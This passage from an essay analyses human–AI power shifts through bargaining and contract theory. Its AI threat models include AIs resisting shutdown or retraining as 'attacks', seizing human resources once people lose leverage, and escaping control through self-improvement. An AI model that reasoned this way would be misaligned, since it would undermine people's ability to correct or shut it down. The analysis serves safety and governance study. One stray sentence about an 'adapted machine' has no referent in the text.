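The war leaves the declining state with 5 and the rising state with 3, less than the 6 and 4 they would have received from a permanent split of 0.6 and 0.4. But the rising state would not remain content with 4, because from the next period on it could expect 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7, from fighting.

The rising state could not solve the problem by being more generous. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that nobody will believe a state's promise to accept less than it could get by fighting. The rising state can therefore credibly promise its rival at most 3 of the 10 from the next period on. That raises the value of waiting to 1 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.7, which is still less than 5. Powell shows that bargaining breaks down whenever the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than what the two sides would save by not fighting.

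The speed of the decline therefore matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.55, waiting would be worth up to 5.05 to that state, and it would keep the peace. Its chance could fall to 0.2 without a war if it fell in six steps of no more than 0.08 each. The declining state cannot rely on promises, but it can insist on concessions in advance. The rising state would have to hand over at least nine-tenths of the prize in each period of the decline, and could then give up only a tenth in each later period.

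In the AI version of this model, people are the declining side, and "war" can stand for any step that involves losses but stops AI from growing stronger, including the halt in Mohseni's two-period example. People could have reason to take such a step even if they did not expect an attack. Fearon stresses that the declining state "fears the peace it will have to accept" after its rival has grown stronger.

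A rising power's promise may fail to bind it even if the power is neither malicious nor insincere. In 1914, German and Austrian leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but Fearon argues that such a promise was hardly worth proposing. A stronger Russia could have pushed somewhat harder without Austria being able to object, and would have been tempted to, whatever its wider aims. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War by itself, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk war. An AI's honesty today would likewise give little assurance that it would keep its promises later, if what it could get by then were very different.

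### Why the problem may be worse between people and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies the same model to AIs that have goals in conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. Goldstein argues that power shifts make a failure to agree especially likely in this case.

AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power, though some abilities appear suddenly. Developers have a financial reason to keep adding both. As AIs take over more of the work of improving AI, each advance could speed up the next. A rapid shift gives the weaker side less time to find allies or reach an understanding, and a sudden jump does not allow the small steps that kept the peace in the example above.

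The evidence for sudden jumps in power is weaker than the evidence for growth. Goldstein cites Wei and colleagues, who found in 2022 that language models improved abruptly on some benchmarks as training used more computation. But Goldstein also warns in the same paper that there is no obvious way to convert a benchmark score into a chance of victory. A model's test scores might jump without it gaining much power over anyone, and it might also gain a great deal of power through steady progress, with no jump in any score.

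Goldstein's more distinctive point is that some of the terms people most want to settle would themselves shift the balance of power. Accepting an off-switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, and letting an AI improve itself a little would weaken people. Compromise is difficult because each side is also bargaining over its position in the next round.

People and AIs may also disagree about who would win a war, because they have never fought one and AI abilities are hard to measure. Goldstein expects some human leaders to assume that AIs will always be docile. Such leaders would in effect put their own chance of victory at 1 and see no reason to bargain. A conflict might also be hard to contain. Armies can spare each other's civilians partly because both sides have civilians to protect, but AIs may have no civilians or cities.

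Some of Goldstein's remedies would preserve people's leverage by limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. Others would make peace more valuable to AIs by giving them property and contract rights, so that they can trade with people, or a place in democratic institutions.

All this applies only while the two sides are fairly evenly matched. Goldstein excludes AIs that are dramatically stronger than humanity, because they would lose almost nothing in a conflict, and compares them to people who step on anthills. Goldstein calls the human-level range wide, but if AI improves at the rate assumed in the argument about power shifts, it may not stay in that range for long. People would then have little time to bargain or fight.

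### How long institutions might outlast leverage

Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, considers how a bargain could fail without war if AI did nearly all human work and most people lost the power to strike. The stronger party would be governments and the people who own the AI economy. Leicht doesn't expect full automation in the foreseeable future but takes the possibility seriously because leading developers are planning for it.

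One account holds that democracy, welfare and charity last only as long as people have hard leverage. On this account, workers won their rights because they could withhold their labor or revolt, and they would lose those rights once they could do neither. Their role as consumers would not protect them, because a government could stop paying welfare and leave the money with taxpayers, who would spend roughly as much. Giving everyone a share of the world's computing power would not help either if the owners could not stop others from taking it.

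Leicht contrasts this with the optimism of Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI and wants to automate all jobs. Mechanize points out that societies have given more to welfare and charity as they have grown richer. Leicht finds this trend hard to dismiss because it continued even as smaller, more technological armies made popular revolt less of a threat. But Leicht doubts that abundance alone would make a good life cheap, because some services stay expensive as everything else gets cheaper, and what people need to live well changes over time.

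Leicht thinks values and institutions depend on more than leverage, so they would probably last for some years after full automation. They would then decay, because the experiences that sustain them would be gone. People support welfare partly because they work, face similar risks and can imagine needing help themselves. A small class of owners might sympathize with everyone else without feeling that they are in the same position. Over time, the owners would find other uses for the money or come to resent the recipients, and benefits would gradually shrink.

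This decay would be hard to reverse. Voters and workers in a democracy can usually correct harmful changes, but without leverage their strikes and boycotts would no longer work, and their votes might count for less. Leicht therefore thinks that even those who lean toward the optimistic view should act as though the veneer were merely thick, because the first clear evidence that they are wrong might come too late to act on.

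Leicht cites the American cuts in foreign aid as evidence that generosity is fragile even when it costs little. The cuts fit the thin-veneer account equally well, since the recipients had very little leverage over the United States to begin with. They are also a weak guide to how a government would treat its own citizens, who can vote. No whole population has yet lost its economic leverage while keeping its legal rights, so Leicht's forecast of slow decay rests mainly on reasoning about how norms survive.

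If Leicht is right, early promises would seem to bind for years before they failed. Leicht wants to use those years to build institutions that can last without labor's leverage, and to keep automation from advancing faster than they do. That could mean keeping people in roles where they add something and helping workers who use AI stay competitive with full automation. Leicht would rather speed up institution-building than slow down AI, partly because AI has benefits and partly because a ban would be hard to sustain politically.

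### Whether people can keep the leverage they have

The advice to preserve leverage is hard to follow because leverage is valuable for what people can get by trading it, and someone will usually make them a good offer. A company hands a task to AI because this is cheaper, and a government allows it because the economy grows. If no promise binds the stronger side, what stops the weaker side from trading away its leverage piece by piece?

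A result in the theory of war suggests that a party might keep conceding power step by step, even if it foresaw the whole process. In *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, Fearon (1996) studied states that bargain over sources of power, such as territory. As Powell explains, Fearon found that the states never fight as long as small concessions shift power only slightly, even though a state that expects each concession to weaken it and lead to another demand would seem to have reason to fight early.

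Suppose a state holds 0.6 of the territory, its chance of winning a war equals its share, and the discount factor and the cost of war are as before. Fighting is then worth 5. If its rival demands 0.01 and the state concedes, it keeps 0.59 this period and can still fight next period, when fighting will be worth 4.9. Conceding is therefore worth 0.59 + 0.9 × 4.9, which is also 5, so the state gains nothing by going to war. The same is true of each further demand of 0.01. After fifty such concessions, the state holds only 0.1, fighting is worth nothing, and its rival can take the rest.

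The state behaves differently when a single concession would shift power a great deal, as when the land includes a mountain pass. How large the shift must be to make war certain depends on how destructive the war would be. Powell calculates that if a war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, the rival's chance of winning must jump by at least 25 percentage points. In 1939, the Winter War began after Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defense of Leningrad. Fearon writes that the Finns resisted largely because they feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more.

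People may therefore find it easier to keep a few decisive controls, such as the power to shut down a data center, than to keep leverage they can give up gradually. Jobs, skills and routine decisions are more like the hundredths of territory, because no single loss seems worth a fight.

Fearon also observes that a declining state would not lose bargaining power if it could commit itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. Preserving human leverage over AI would also require a commitment, and people who distrust AI's promises have some reason to doubt that they would keep their own. A law could forbid anyone to hand certain controls to AI, but a later legislature could repeal it if it were offered enough in return.

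Leverage can also be expensive to maintain. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. Eisenhower seems to have believed that deterrence would work, but doubted that the country could bear the expense. People who wanted to stay able to run essential industries without AI would likewise have to pay for staff and equipment they hoped never to need, and they would face pressure every year to cut the cost.

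### Whether a rising power can bind itself

The rising side also has its own interest in being trusted, which is missing from the pessimistic view. Fearon notes that a rising state may want to limit its new strength, or transfer some of it, to avoid being attacked. In the earlier example, war leaves the rising state with 3. If it limits its strength so that its rival's chance of winning falls only to 0.55, it can secure peace by giving up today's prize and still end up with about 4.95. But it is hard to show the rival that the limit is real and will last.

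In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, so that they would not be tempted to attack first. Two problems recur in their analysis: the gains from breaking a promise may grow to far exceed any penalty agreed on today, and a government's intentions may change as its leaders or its power change.

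| Mechanism | How it would reassure rivals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Breaking it would damage the country's reputation | A dominant state may no longer care |
| Money spent in advance | Only a sincere state would seem willing to pay | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Assets in escrow | A third party would keep them after a breach | They may come to look trivial, or the state may seize them back |
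| Limits built into AI systems | The systems would be unable or unwilling to help with an attack | Rivals cannot easily check them, and successor systems may lack them |
| Weapons that fire only after an attack | They would be useless for striking first | The state may have other weapons or deceive the sensors |
| Automatic shutdown of key assets | A first strike would trigger it | The state may build replacements, and a false alarm could be disastrous |

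Patell and Guest use a simple model to show which penalties could work. Suppose an aggressive state would gain 100 from dominating its rivals. A penalty of 10 for doing so would not stop it, but a penalty of 120 would. Spending 120 in advance would not stop it, because the money is gone whether or not the state later keeps its word. The seller of the adapted machine could not recover its 8 for the same reason. An aggressive state may even be more eager to pay in advance than a peaceful one, since it has more to gain from being left alone until it is strong.

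Escrow is among the more promising options because the state would forfeit the assets only if it broke its promise. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host country could destroy the chips if it saw an attack begin, so the United States would have to strike its rival and the host at the same time. They acknowledge that this is far outside what governments would currently consider. They also admit that their measures would probably not completely reassure rivals who were sure that the United States would gain a decisive advantage and that it wanted to use that advantage against them.

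Reassuring the declining state is easier if it is unsure how its rival will behave later. In the running example, suppose the declining state receives all of today's prize and thinks its rival might go on giving it 0.6 per period. It would keep the peace if it were at least 69 percent sure of this, even if it expected almost nothing otherwise. Patell and Guest add that reassurance may need to last only until the other countries catch up.

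People would have less reason to expect to catch up with AI, so a promise from AI might have to last indefinitely. It would also have to survive the replacement of one model by the next. Patell and Guest doubt that anyone can yet make a system's behavior persist reliably through many generations of successors, and warn that a method for doing so could lock in bad principles as well as good ones. But people train AI systems and can test them before the systems become powerful, an opportunity that states don't have with their rivals.

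The escrow proposal is consistent with the pessimists' claim that a promise needs leverage behind it, but an early agreement can create that leverage. If an AI's chips sit where people can destroy them, its promise binds because people can still impose a loss on it. The agreement could also slow the piecemeal loss of leverage if it placed the chips with a third party that had no authority to return them a few at a time. Without such a deposit, the terms would have to be self-enforcing, meaning that the AI gained more by keeping them than by breaking them.

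## The view that continued dealings and law can hold terms in place

People keep many agreements that no court would enforce, because they want to keep dealing with each other. A shopkeeper who cheats a regular customer makes a single gain but can lose years of business. An AI strong enough to break its terms might keep them for the same reason, if it expected to gain more from future dealings with people than from seizing what they have now. People would need to keep having something to offer, but the arrangement would not require good intentions from the AI or an enforcer stronger than both sides.

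### How an agreement can survive without an enforcer

Thomas and Worrall worked out when such an agreement can last between a foreign company and a host state. In each period, the company decides how much to invest, the investment produces output, and the host decides how much of the output the company may take home. The host can keep all of it, and the company's only response is never to invest there again. The host would then get nothing more, because the model assumes it can't run the project alone. The host therefore honors the agreement only if its share of the output today, plus the discounted value of its future shares, is at least as large as the output it could seize.

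Suppose output is 10 per period and the discount factor is 0.9. A host that seizes the output gets 10 once. If it keeps the agreement and receives x every period, those payments are worth x/(1 − 0.9), or 10x. The host therefore needs at least 1 per period to keep the agreement, which leaves the company as much as 9, even though the host could take everything at any time.

In the AI version, AI takes the host's place and people take the company's. Suppose there is also an even chance after each period that AI stops needing people and gains nothing more from the agreement. AI then values next period's payment at 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, of today's. Payments of x per period are worth x/0.55 in total, so AI must receive at least 5.5 per period. People's terms worsen while AI still needs them, because AI has less to lose by ending a relationship that may soon be useless to it.

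People may be unable to afford this. If supplying what AI needs costs them 5 per period, they can pay 1 out of an output of 10, but not 5.5. A deal with a smaller investment might still work, because Thomas and Worrall assume that each extra unit of investment adds less output than the one before. For example, if output is the square root of 20 times the investment, investing 5 produces 10, but investing 1 still produces about 4.5. With only 4.5 to seize, AI would settle for about 2.5, and people would have about 1 left after their costs.

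A partly independent AI would also have to receive more to keep the agreement. If it could seize the output and then produce 6 per period by itself, breaking the agreement would be worth 10 + 0.9 × 60, or 64, so it would have to receive at least 6.4 per period to comply.

### Why investment starts low and payments come late

The company in this example could invest 5 and pay the host 1 in every period, but it does better by delaying the payments. A host that doesn't mind risk cares about the total discounted value of its payments, whatever their dates. Only payments still to come give it a reason not to seize the investment. At first, the company therefore pays nothing and invests little, so that the host has little to seize. As the promised payments draw nearer, they become more valuable to the host, and the company can safely invest more.

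Applied to the example, the company's best plan looks like this:

| Period | Company invests | Output | Host receives | Discounted value of company's profits from then on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 6.4 | 0 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 0 | 42.2 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 0 | 41.1 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 9.8 | 0.8 | 40.2 |
| 6 onward | 5 | 10 | 1 | 40 |

In period 1, the host could seize 6.4, but the payments that begin in period 5 are already worth that much to it. The company would have received only 40 if it had invested 5 and paid 1 from the start, so it gains 2.3 from the delay.

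The company's expected return falls over time because the payments it postponed come due. This looks like Vernon's obsolescing bargain, but the host has learned nothing and the company has no large sunk investment, since its capital wears out every period. So the original agreement can include a rising share for the stronger party. People could not tell from a rise in AI's share alone whether AI was breaking its terms.

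The slow start also depends on who sets the terms. The table shows the best plan for the company, but a host with more bargaining power could insist on payments worth at least 10 from the outset, and the company could then safely invest 5 immediately. If the host and the company were both very impatient, with discount factors below 0.5 in this example, investment would never reach 5, and the host's share would rise until the company only broke even.

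Thomas and Worrall also let output vary by chance. An unusually good year gives the host more to seize, so the company has to promise it more, and the promise does not shrink in later bad years.

### Whether people would carry out a threat to walk away

All of this relies on the company's threat to leave forever, which would hurt the company too. If the host seized one year's output and then offered to start again, both sides would gain by accepting. Thomas and Worrall consider a milder punishment, in which the relationship returns to its first stage of low investment and no payments. The host then loses less by seizing the output, so it has to receive about 3.9 per period in the example instead of 1. That leaves the company 1.1 after its costs instead of 4. The agreement survives, but people who could not bring themselves to cut AI off would similarly get much less from it.

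A punishment can also lose its force once used. After Brazil nationalized a telephone company in 1962, the US Congress passed the Hickenlooper Amendment, which required the president to suspend aid to governments that seized American property and did not settle within six months. The United States invoked it once, in 1963, against Sri Lanka, which had taken over the facilities of several American oil companies. According to Thomas and Worrall, Sri Lanka then nationalized almost all the other petroleum marketing facilities as well, because it had already lost its aid. People who responded to a minor breach by ending all cooperation with AI could likewise have nothing left to deter a major one.

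### What a known last date does to an agreement

Suppose both sides know that their dealings will end after period 10. In the last period, AI can take 10 or accept 1. It has no later payments to lose, so it takes 10. People foresee this and supply nothing in period 10. AI then has no later payments to lose in period 9, so people supply nothing then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so cooperation never begins.

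This is a problem for staged hand-overs. In the early 1970s, some host countries favored "fade-in" agreements, which gradually transferred ownership to them. The Andean Pact countries required new foreign firms to sell 51 percent of their ownership over 15 to 20 years. If a company will have nothing more to offer once the schedule ends, the host has less and less reason to treat it well as that date approaches. A dated plan to give AI control of power stations, then chip factories, then repairs would have the same weakness. A forecast of when AI will become fully independent could do as much damage as a date in a contract if both sides believed it.

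An uncertain end is less harmful than a known one. In the earlier example, AI had an even chance of becoming independent after each period, and an agreement was still possible at a higher price. People could also withhold something valuable without setting a date to hand it over, or refuse to hand over the last item until AI had paid for it in full.

Companies have used similar methods. Thomas and Worrall cite Moran's evidence that chemical and petrochemical firms split investments into stages, even though this was less efficient, so that they would have "something new to offer" when a host government pressed them. Imperial Oil cancelled a tar sands project in Canada in 1981, and when the work resumed it was to proceed in six stages. Other companies placed parts of an operation in different countries, or chose technology that was hard to run without outside help.

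A mining company with a research laboratory could keep offering something new to a host country that had none. People would find this harder with AI, which may itself become the main source of inventions. People would then have to find new ways to be useful faster than AI learned to do without them.

### Giving AIs the right to trade

An AI can't have a stake in future dealings if it has no right to keep what it earns. To address this, the law professor Peter Salib and Goldstein, who applied the theory of war to AI, propose giving capable AIs the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage (*AI Rights for Human Safety*, 2026). Corporations already have these rights, and the proposal doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

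Under current law, AIs are property, and a company may delete or retrain one whose goals differ from its own. An AI able to plan ahead would expect this. Threatening to punish it for bad behavior would add little, since it already expects to lose everything. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these illustrative payoffs:

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
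| People leave AI alone | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Shutting the AI down or retraining it counts as an attack by people. By attacking, each side gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks. Both therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by staying peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

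A right not to be deleted would not reliably solve the problem. People could still make the AI work for them, but they would have to treat it well enough that obeying was worth more than the 1,000 it could get by fighting. They would also need to get more than 3,000 themselves, because they could get that much by leaving it alone. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999. People would also lose whatever the AI gained from such a right, so they would be tempted to withdraw it later.

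A contract not to attack would fail too, because a successful attack might leave no court to hear the case. But courts could enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 trades are worth slightly more than the 5,000 gained from a surprise attack. The agreement would unravel if either side knew which trade would be the last.

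That count ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just increase the number of trades required, but more trades are not always enough. If each side values the next trade at 0.9 of the present one, an endless series of trades is worth only 30. Trade has to be frequent as well as lasting. With a discount factor of 0.9 per year, each side would need at least 167 trades a year to make peace worth more than an attack. If AI also had a 50% chance each year of no longer needing people, AI would need 917. Salib and Goldstein expect many billions of contracts, so these numbers need not be a barrier. The result depends on how the yearly value of trade compares with what AI could gain by seizing everything at once, and the chosen payoffs can't show how the two compare in practice.

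Even very valuable trade does not guarantee peace, because attacking is still the best response to someone who is about to attack. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better to attack first when it thinks the probability of being attacked is above 50 percent. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to 83 percent. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant these rights before AIs become dangerous. This would be a believable sign that people meant to trade, because they would be giving up some of the profit they could extract from weaker AIs.

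There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite a randomized trial in which Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. They also cite a study that found less religious conflict today in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. But neither case involved one side learning to do all of the other's work.

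Like Goldstein's argument about war, the proposal does not cover AIs that could overpower people with little loss to themselves. Salib and Goldstein also exclude weak systems, because people can switch them off. The proposal therefore covers AIs of "moderate power," which they think could include some that are far more capable than people.

An AI could use its new wealth to move out of that range. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights, including a ban on self-improvement without human oversight and limits on buying weapons or political influence. They would not grant AIs a right to copy themselves or a broad right to privacy. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so courts could punish small offenses with small penalties instead of the all-or-nothing punishment that failed against Sri Lanka.

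Salib and Goldstein argue that if these safeguards failed, people would at least have delayed a conflict that would otherwise have come at once. This reply depends on their premise that humans and AIs start in a prisoner's dilemma. If an AI would have remained peaceful without rights, helping it grow rich could create a new danger.

### Why a dominant AI might still show restraint

*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) covers the stronger AIs that Salib and Goldstein leave out. Thompson imagines an AI that cares nothing for people but wants the zinc they produce, and argues that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot punish the AI, they have nowhere else to go, and the AI is short-sighted.

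If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't punish it but can move to territory controlled by a rival AI, the local AI limits what it takes so they will stay. If they are trapped, a patient AI still leaves them enough to keep producing, much as a ruler taxes subjects whose work supports the state.

The last case depends on whether the AI gains more from taxation or theft. Suppose it can either tax people 4 per period indefinitely, or take 10 now and only 1 per period afterward because people would then produce so little. With a discount factor of 0.9, taxation is worth 40 and theft 19, so the AI taxes. It would steal only if its discount factor were below two-thirds.

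Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But its incentive to tax people rather than steal from them depends on how long it will want what they produce. If there is an even chance each period that it will stop wanting zinc from people, the tax is worth about 7.3 to it and theft about 10.8. Even an AI that expected to live forever would then choose theft, as a short-sighted one would.

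Thompson also considers an AI with only one opportunity to deal with people, the situation that made cooperation unravel. People could produce only what they need to live, leaving almost nothing to steal. If the AI wanted more, it would have to pay in advance, and it would do so if it valued the later delivery more than other uses of its time and resources. This would protect people even in a final period, but only if they could all hold back production together. The model also leaves out any way for the AI to force them to work.

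Avoiding the worst outcome is a much lower standard than keeping agreed terms. In Thompson's model of repeated dealings, the AI never trades once people can't punish it or leave, because taking without payment is always more profitable. Thompson acknowledges that people do worse as their position weakens, and that the AI could act like a slave-owner who provides food and healthcare because healthy slaves produce more. In that case, people who had negotiated a large share of AI's output would lose nearly all of it.

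### If AI needs nothing from people

These arguments rely on AI continuing to want something from people. In Mohseni's model, worthwhile exchange can end even before AI is fully independent. Salib and Goldstein agree that their proposal would fail against an AI that was better than people at everything and had no shortages.

They reply that people can keep a comparative advantage as long as AI is short of some resource. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour pays an accountant $300 for a tax return that she could prepare herself in half an hour, because that half hour would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI short of computer chips might likewise hire people to maintain its servers and use the chips for more valuable work. People don't need advanced chips to live, and in return the AI could give them things it can easily provide, such as vaccine formulas.

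The argument fails if AI is short of energy, because people use energy too, and an AI that could do their work with less would have reason to take their supply. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might end the shortage by building fusion reactors, leaving chips as its main constraint. But an AI that could use extra energy to make and run more chips would still have a use for the energy people consume. Human labor would remain safe only if the AI's scarcest resource were something it could not get by taking what people live on.

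Thompson offers another reply, for an AI that doesn't want human resources but causes harm as it pursues its goals. People might pay it to cause less harm, as the neighbors of a polluting factory might pay the owner to cut emissions. But people would need to offer something the AI valued, and a self-sufficient AI might value nothing they had. If it did want something of theirs, it might be able to take it.

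### Whether AIs would share a law with people

The best reply to the objection is that AIs might need a legal system for their dealings with one another, even if they needed nothing from people. In the 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson compares living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly want a country that will respect their property. Hanson argues that if robots kept the peace with people under the same law they used among themselves, people could live comfortably on what they owned. In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson points out that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to live peacefully with strangers who think and act differently.

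In Thomas and Worrall's model, a host that takes the company's property loses its future dealings with the company. An AI that robbed people under a shared law could also damage the rules that protect its own property from other AIs. Suppose people own 1 percent of all wealth, and the AIs would lose a fifth of theirs if their legal system collapsed. The AIs could then expect to lose more than they gained by taking people's property if doing so raised the chance of collapse by more than about 5 percentage points.

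AIs might, however, be able to exclude people from legal protection without endangering the rules among themselves. Legal systems have often treated a wealthy but weak group differently from everyone else. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Edward I, who expelled the Jews from England when his loans from them came due. They also describe how the Inquisition in Portugal seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Those seizures also hurt other merchants, because foreign lenders could not recover money from a merchant in prison and became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant. People would be safest if their property and contracts were so entangled with those of AIs that nobody could cancel one set without disrupting the other.

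Some critics think Hanson sets the aim too low. One commenter on the original post replied that if people could build robots to value obeying the law, they could also give them other values. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a response on the forum LessWrong, argues that an AI that wanted people to flourish would in principle be far better for them than one that only traded with them. Their argument is a good reason to keep working on alignment, but it doesn't weaken the case for having a shared law in case that work falls short.

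If Hanson is right, people have reason to bring AIs into existing law early, before AIs develop a separate system that need not include people. Salib and Goldstein would also rather grant AIs rights too early than too late. Their main worry about acting early is that the rights might be very hard to withdraw once AIs had become part of everyday life. They expect people would still unite to withdraw them after a serious attack, but by then the AIs might be strong enough to resist.

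## The view that terms fixed too early may be the wrong terms

Salib and Goldstein worry that AI rights granted early might be hard to withdraw, but the same is true of any binding terms. If people find a way to hold a much stronger AI to an agreement, they will probably be bound by it too. They will also have chosen its terms when they knew least about what AI could do and what they would want from it.

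According to Forethought, many people think lasting agreements about a world with advanced AI should wait until people know more about that world and have had time to reflect. But GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report on legal tools for long-term agreements, argues that the more AI changes economic and political power, the more important and difficult it is to settle terms beforehand. People who take the difficulty seriously can wait, or they can sign an early agreement that settles less.

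### A contract about an event nobody could define

The AI developer OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had this problem for almost seven years. In 2019, OpenAI agreed to license to Microsoft some of the technologies it developed before reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Willison (2026) points out in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a contract that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs a more concrete definition.

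The companies tried several substitutes. According to documents the press described in 2024, they had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if AGI came first, but its share of OpenAI's revenue would still end once the panel verified AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that these payments would instead continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," up to a fixed total. Willison thinks this ended the clause.

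OpenAI and Microsoft had put a date and a sum of money in place of an event they could not define. They could keep correcting the clause because OpenAI still needed Microsoft's computing power and Microsoft still wanted OpenAI's models. People who signed a similarly vague agreement with AI might discover the problem only after they had lost the leverage to correct it.

### How much to think before signing

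More thought before signing is not always a remedy. Tirole (2008) shows in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* that parties can also think too much, because some of their effort goes into protecting themselves from each other.

Suppose a buyer orders a standard design that has an even chance of being unsuitable. An unsuitable design will be worth 40 less to the buyer than another design, which neither side has thought of yet. The seller can switch to the better design after delivery at no cost, but the two sides will split the gain of 40 equally, so the buyer will have to pay another 20. This is a hold-up. Both sides know it may happen, so they agree on an initial price 10 lower than they would for a design they knew to be right.

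Before signing, the buyer can spend 3 to find out whether the standard design is unsuitable and, if so, which design would be better. Ordering the better design from the start means giving up the discount of 10 but avoids the later charge of 20. An even chance of saving 10 is worth more than 3, so the buyer investigates. The two sides together gain nothing from this, because switching designs later would have cost them nothing overall. A seller who expects the buyer to investigate will also treat an order for the standard design as a sign that it is suitable, and will offer no discount. The buyer therefore ends up 3 worse off than if nobody had investigated.

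Tirole measures how incomplete a contract is by the probability that its design will have to change later. In this example, the buyer spends 3 to reduce that probability from 50 percent to zero, which makes the contract too complete.

The answer is different if late changes are expensive. If switching designs after delivery costs 10, finding the right one in advance saves the two sides 5 on average, which is more than the 3 it costs. If late changes are costly enough, the parties think too little, because each bears only part of the cost of a mistake. People making terms with AI would so do best to focus on whatever will be hardest to change. Two willing parties can quickly revise a percentage, but they may not be able to change the goals of an AI that already runs much of the economy.

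Tirole also finds that each side tends to look for bad news about its own position and has little reason to share what would help the other. A seller who notices the flaw in the standard design does better to stay quiet, give the discount of 10 and collect 20 later. An AI that was better than people at foreseeing the effects of a contract could do the same. Competition among sellers does not generally reduce the buyer's spending on precautions, since the buyer will depend on whichever seller it chooses. Trust does reduce that spending, because a buyer who can rely on the seller to keep to the spirit of the deal has less need to search for traps.

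Waiting also avoids the cost of thinking. Suppose the right design will be obvious to both sides tomorrow. The buyer is then content to sign today only if its half of the cost of delay is at least 3, so delay must cost the project at least 6. But Tirole assumes that each side's bargaining power stays the same while they wait, and people cannot count on that with AI.

### Rigid terms and flexible terms

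People could also sign early but leave room for adjustment. Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, argue that this room gives the parties something to quarrel about.

In Hart and Moore's model, a court can enforce the letter of a contract but not its spirit. A caterer has to deliver the wedding cake, for example, but no judge will check whether the icing was as good as it could have been. Each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows. A side that gets less retaliates by holding back on the parts of the job no court can enforce. Hart and Moore call this shading.

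Suppose a product is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing. If they leave the price open, the buyer feels entitled to pay 0 and the seller feels entitled to 100. At any price in between, their disappointments add up to 100. If each unit of disappointment causes 0.2 units of damage through shading, they lose 20 of the 100 they could have shared. Fixing the price in advance avoids this loss. Hart and Moore think a price fixed in a competitive market seems fair later because neither side could have done better elsewhere at the time.

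A fixed price may prevent a worthwhile trade when circumstances change. Hart and Moore give an example with three possible situations, in which each side can refuse to trade.

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Joint gain at a fixed price of 9 | Joint gain at a fixed price of 10 | Joint gain if the price can be 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 9 | 0, buyer refuses | 9 |
| 20 | 10 | 0, seller refuses | 10 | 10 |
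| 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 19.8, after a quarrel over 1 |

If the three situations are equally likely, the flexible contract is worth about 12.9 on average, while the better fixed price is worth only 10. But if the last situation has a 98 percent probability and the other two have 1 percent each, either fixed price is slightly better than the flexible contract. Flexibility is therefore most useful when the parties know little about the future, as is true of anyone making terms with AI today.

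Hart and Moore also explain when people should wait to sign a contract. A couple planning a wedding in six months should agree on a price with the caterer now. If the wedding is five years away, it may be better to wait, because market prices could move so far that one side would feel cheated by the old price. Moran described something similar in mining, where success made early concessions look far too generous. An agreement with AI meant to last for decades would be even more likely to cause this kind of resentment.

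Laboratory evidence supports the basic trade-off. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart, Fehr and Zehnder 2011) found significant shading under flexible contracts and much less under rigid ones. The subjects were people, and an AI might not resent a bad price, but people would be on one side of any agreement with AI, and their resentment could damage it. People might not accept even a rigid agreement as fair, because there is no competitive market in which all of humanity could choose among rival AI populations.

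The theory does help people decide what to fix. Hart and Moore expect parties to fix terms on which their interests conflict sharply, such as price, and to leave open terms on which they conflict less. Someone hiring a musician might fix the fee and choose the composer on the night, if the musician doesn't much mind what they play. Similarly, people could fix their minimum share of what AI produces and leave open whether they receive it as money, computing time or medical care.

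### When enforcement protects a mistake

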